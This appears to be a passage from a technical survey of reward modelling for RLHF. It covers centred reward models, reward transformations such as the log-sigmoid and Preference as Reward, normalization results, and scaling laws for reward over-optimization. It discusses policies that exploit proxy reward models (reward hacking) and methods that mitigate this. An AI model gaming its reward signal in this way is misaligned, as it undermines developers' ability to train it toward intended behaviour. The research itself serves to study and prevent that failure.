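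The benefits carried over to reinforcement learning. Over five epochs, a policy trained against the centred reward model kept improving according to ArmoRM, while one trained against the standard model stopped improving in the second half. In a test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the centred model led to answers that were 39% shorter and a length-adjusted win rate of 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the standard model.

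At the strongest setting, centring raised the reward model's accuracy on pairs with subtle differences from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered its accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, and the overall score hardly changed. *BaseReward* (2025) tried a similar zero-centring penalty on reward models that also process images and left it out of the recommended setup.

Growing margins can also destabilize training directly if a method reuses them as targets. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two preferences was stronger and used the weaker one's current margin as a target for the stronger. In their DPO version, the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode, so they clipped the targets to a fixed range and computed them from a slowly changing copy of the model.

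### Reshaping the reward before optimization

Developers can also transform a reward before the search uses it. The table compares three measures of how an answer fares against a fixed reference answer. The raw reward difference is unbounded, while the other two level off.

| Chance of winning | Raw reward difference | Logarithm of the chance | The chance itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
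| 90% | 2.20 | −0.11 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.010 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 | 0.999 |

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the logarithm of the chance:

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

To derive this, they call an answer good if it beats the reference answer. Their target policy multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer by *p*^(1/β), where *p* is the chance that the answer is good. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the same probability by exp(*u*/β), so the two match when *u* = log *p*.

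At a beta of 1, raising an answer's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times more likely relative to other answers under the raw reward, but only 1% more likely under the transformed one. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell a 99% answer from a 99.9% one.

"Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models" describes an experiment in which small reward models were trained on dialogue data, then used with PPO to train a version of PaLM 2 for 20,000 steps at several KL penalty strengths. For helpfulness, the reference reward was an estimate of the 85th percentile for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The transformed reward gave better results at every level of KL divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 evaluator. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as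 the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their flaws.

The transformation changes the spacing of the rewards but keeps the answers to each prompt in the same order, so it didn't correct any rankings within a prompt. It shrinks differences between answers that already score well while preserving most of the difference between poor and acceptable ones, which no single value of beta can do. A larger beta doesn't explain the gain, because the comparison covered similar KL divergences. Reaching those divergences took penalty coefficients between about 0.09 and 0.29 with the raw reward, but only 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed reward.

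Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected in theory, because subtracting the same constant from every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a suitable reference reward for each prompt made results worse.

Reward size can change the ranking of answers when developers add the scores of several reward models. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities with one that has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. The raw rewards for each answer sum to about 4.4. If the margins from the reward model for the second quality doubled, the second answer would rank higher, even under best-of-n sampling. Adding the transformed rewards favours the first answer, which would be about 1.8 times as likely as the second if they started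 out equally probable.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) directly use the chance that an answer is preferred to a reference answer as the reward, averaged over ten reference answers. They call this method Preference as Reward (PAR). They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 prompts, and a DeepSeek model compared the trained model's answers with those of the supervised model it started from. The table gives win rates adjusted for length.

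| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean and divide by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale linearly between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Normalizing by the standard deviation didn't prevent the collapse. The penalty coefficient, beta, was only 0.005, so a gain of one standard deviation in reward could offset the penalty on a KL divergence of up to 200. Normalization makes the reward scale predictable, but it doesn't prevent collapse if beta is too small for that scale. Clipping also failed, probably because its limits rose with the policy's average reward.

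Rescaling rewards by their minimum and maximum worked far better, even though it is linear and so preserves the order and relative spacing of the answers at any moment. The range of a set of rewards is usually several times their standard deviation, so dividing by the range acts like a larger beta. This suggests that reward scale was a large part of the problem in these runs. In a separate test, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but improved the win rate. A fixed ceiling on the reward had a similar effect.

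The log-sigmoid result conflicts with the method's earlier success. The models and data were different, and the penalty coefficient was a quarter of the smallest that Wang and colleagues used for helpfulness. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, so very poor answers can still produce large negative rewards.

Part of PAR's advantage comes from steadier training of the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards, and has little to do with extreme answers. Fu and colleagues found that large rewards made the critic's training unstable, and PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. In tests on another dataset, PPO with raw rewards collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B but not on Qwen3-4B. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was to keep quality high for longer, which made the choice of when to stop training less critical.

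### Over-optimization of reward models since 2022

In the standard experiment on this problem, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and measured the gold reward while optimizing against the proxies. As the policy's KL divergence *K* from the reference model grew, the gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to √K and then fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

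Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. In their theory, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation *s*. Given *M* comparisons, no policy can improve the average gold reward by more than

$$s\,\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt, and even the best of those is only so far above average. If *pM* is 100, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations, and raising the KL divergence beyond 5.3 can't increase it. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the limit is 4.5 standard deviations, reached at a divergence of 9.9.

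Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward. It held both for best-of-n sampling and for a method that reweights the reference model's answers by their rewards.

This limit does not depend on margin size. The upper bound is the same whether the labels are noisy or always favour the better answer, although in the second case the logistic loss has no finite optimum. The bound holds however developers use the comparisons, so rescaling the reward cannot raise it. However, the theory assumes that nothing can be learned from the comparisons about answers outside the data, whereas real reward models generalize, sometimes badly. The bound also levels off where the 2022 curves fell, so it doesn't explain how much harm a wrong ranking can do.

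Aouad and colleagues set a fixed limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty coefficient. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy within that limit, so developers who use this method don't need to normalize the rewards or retune beta as margins grow. They still have to choose the limit, which, according to the theory, should increase with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.
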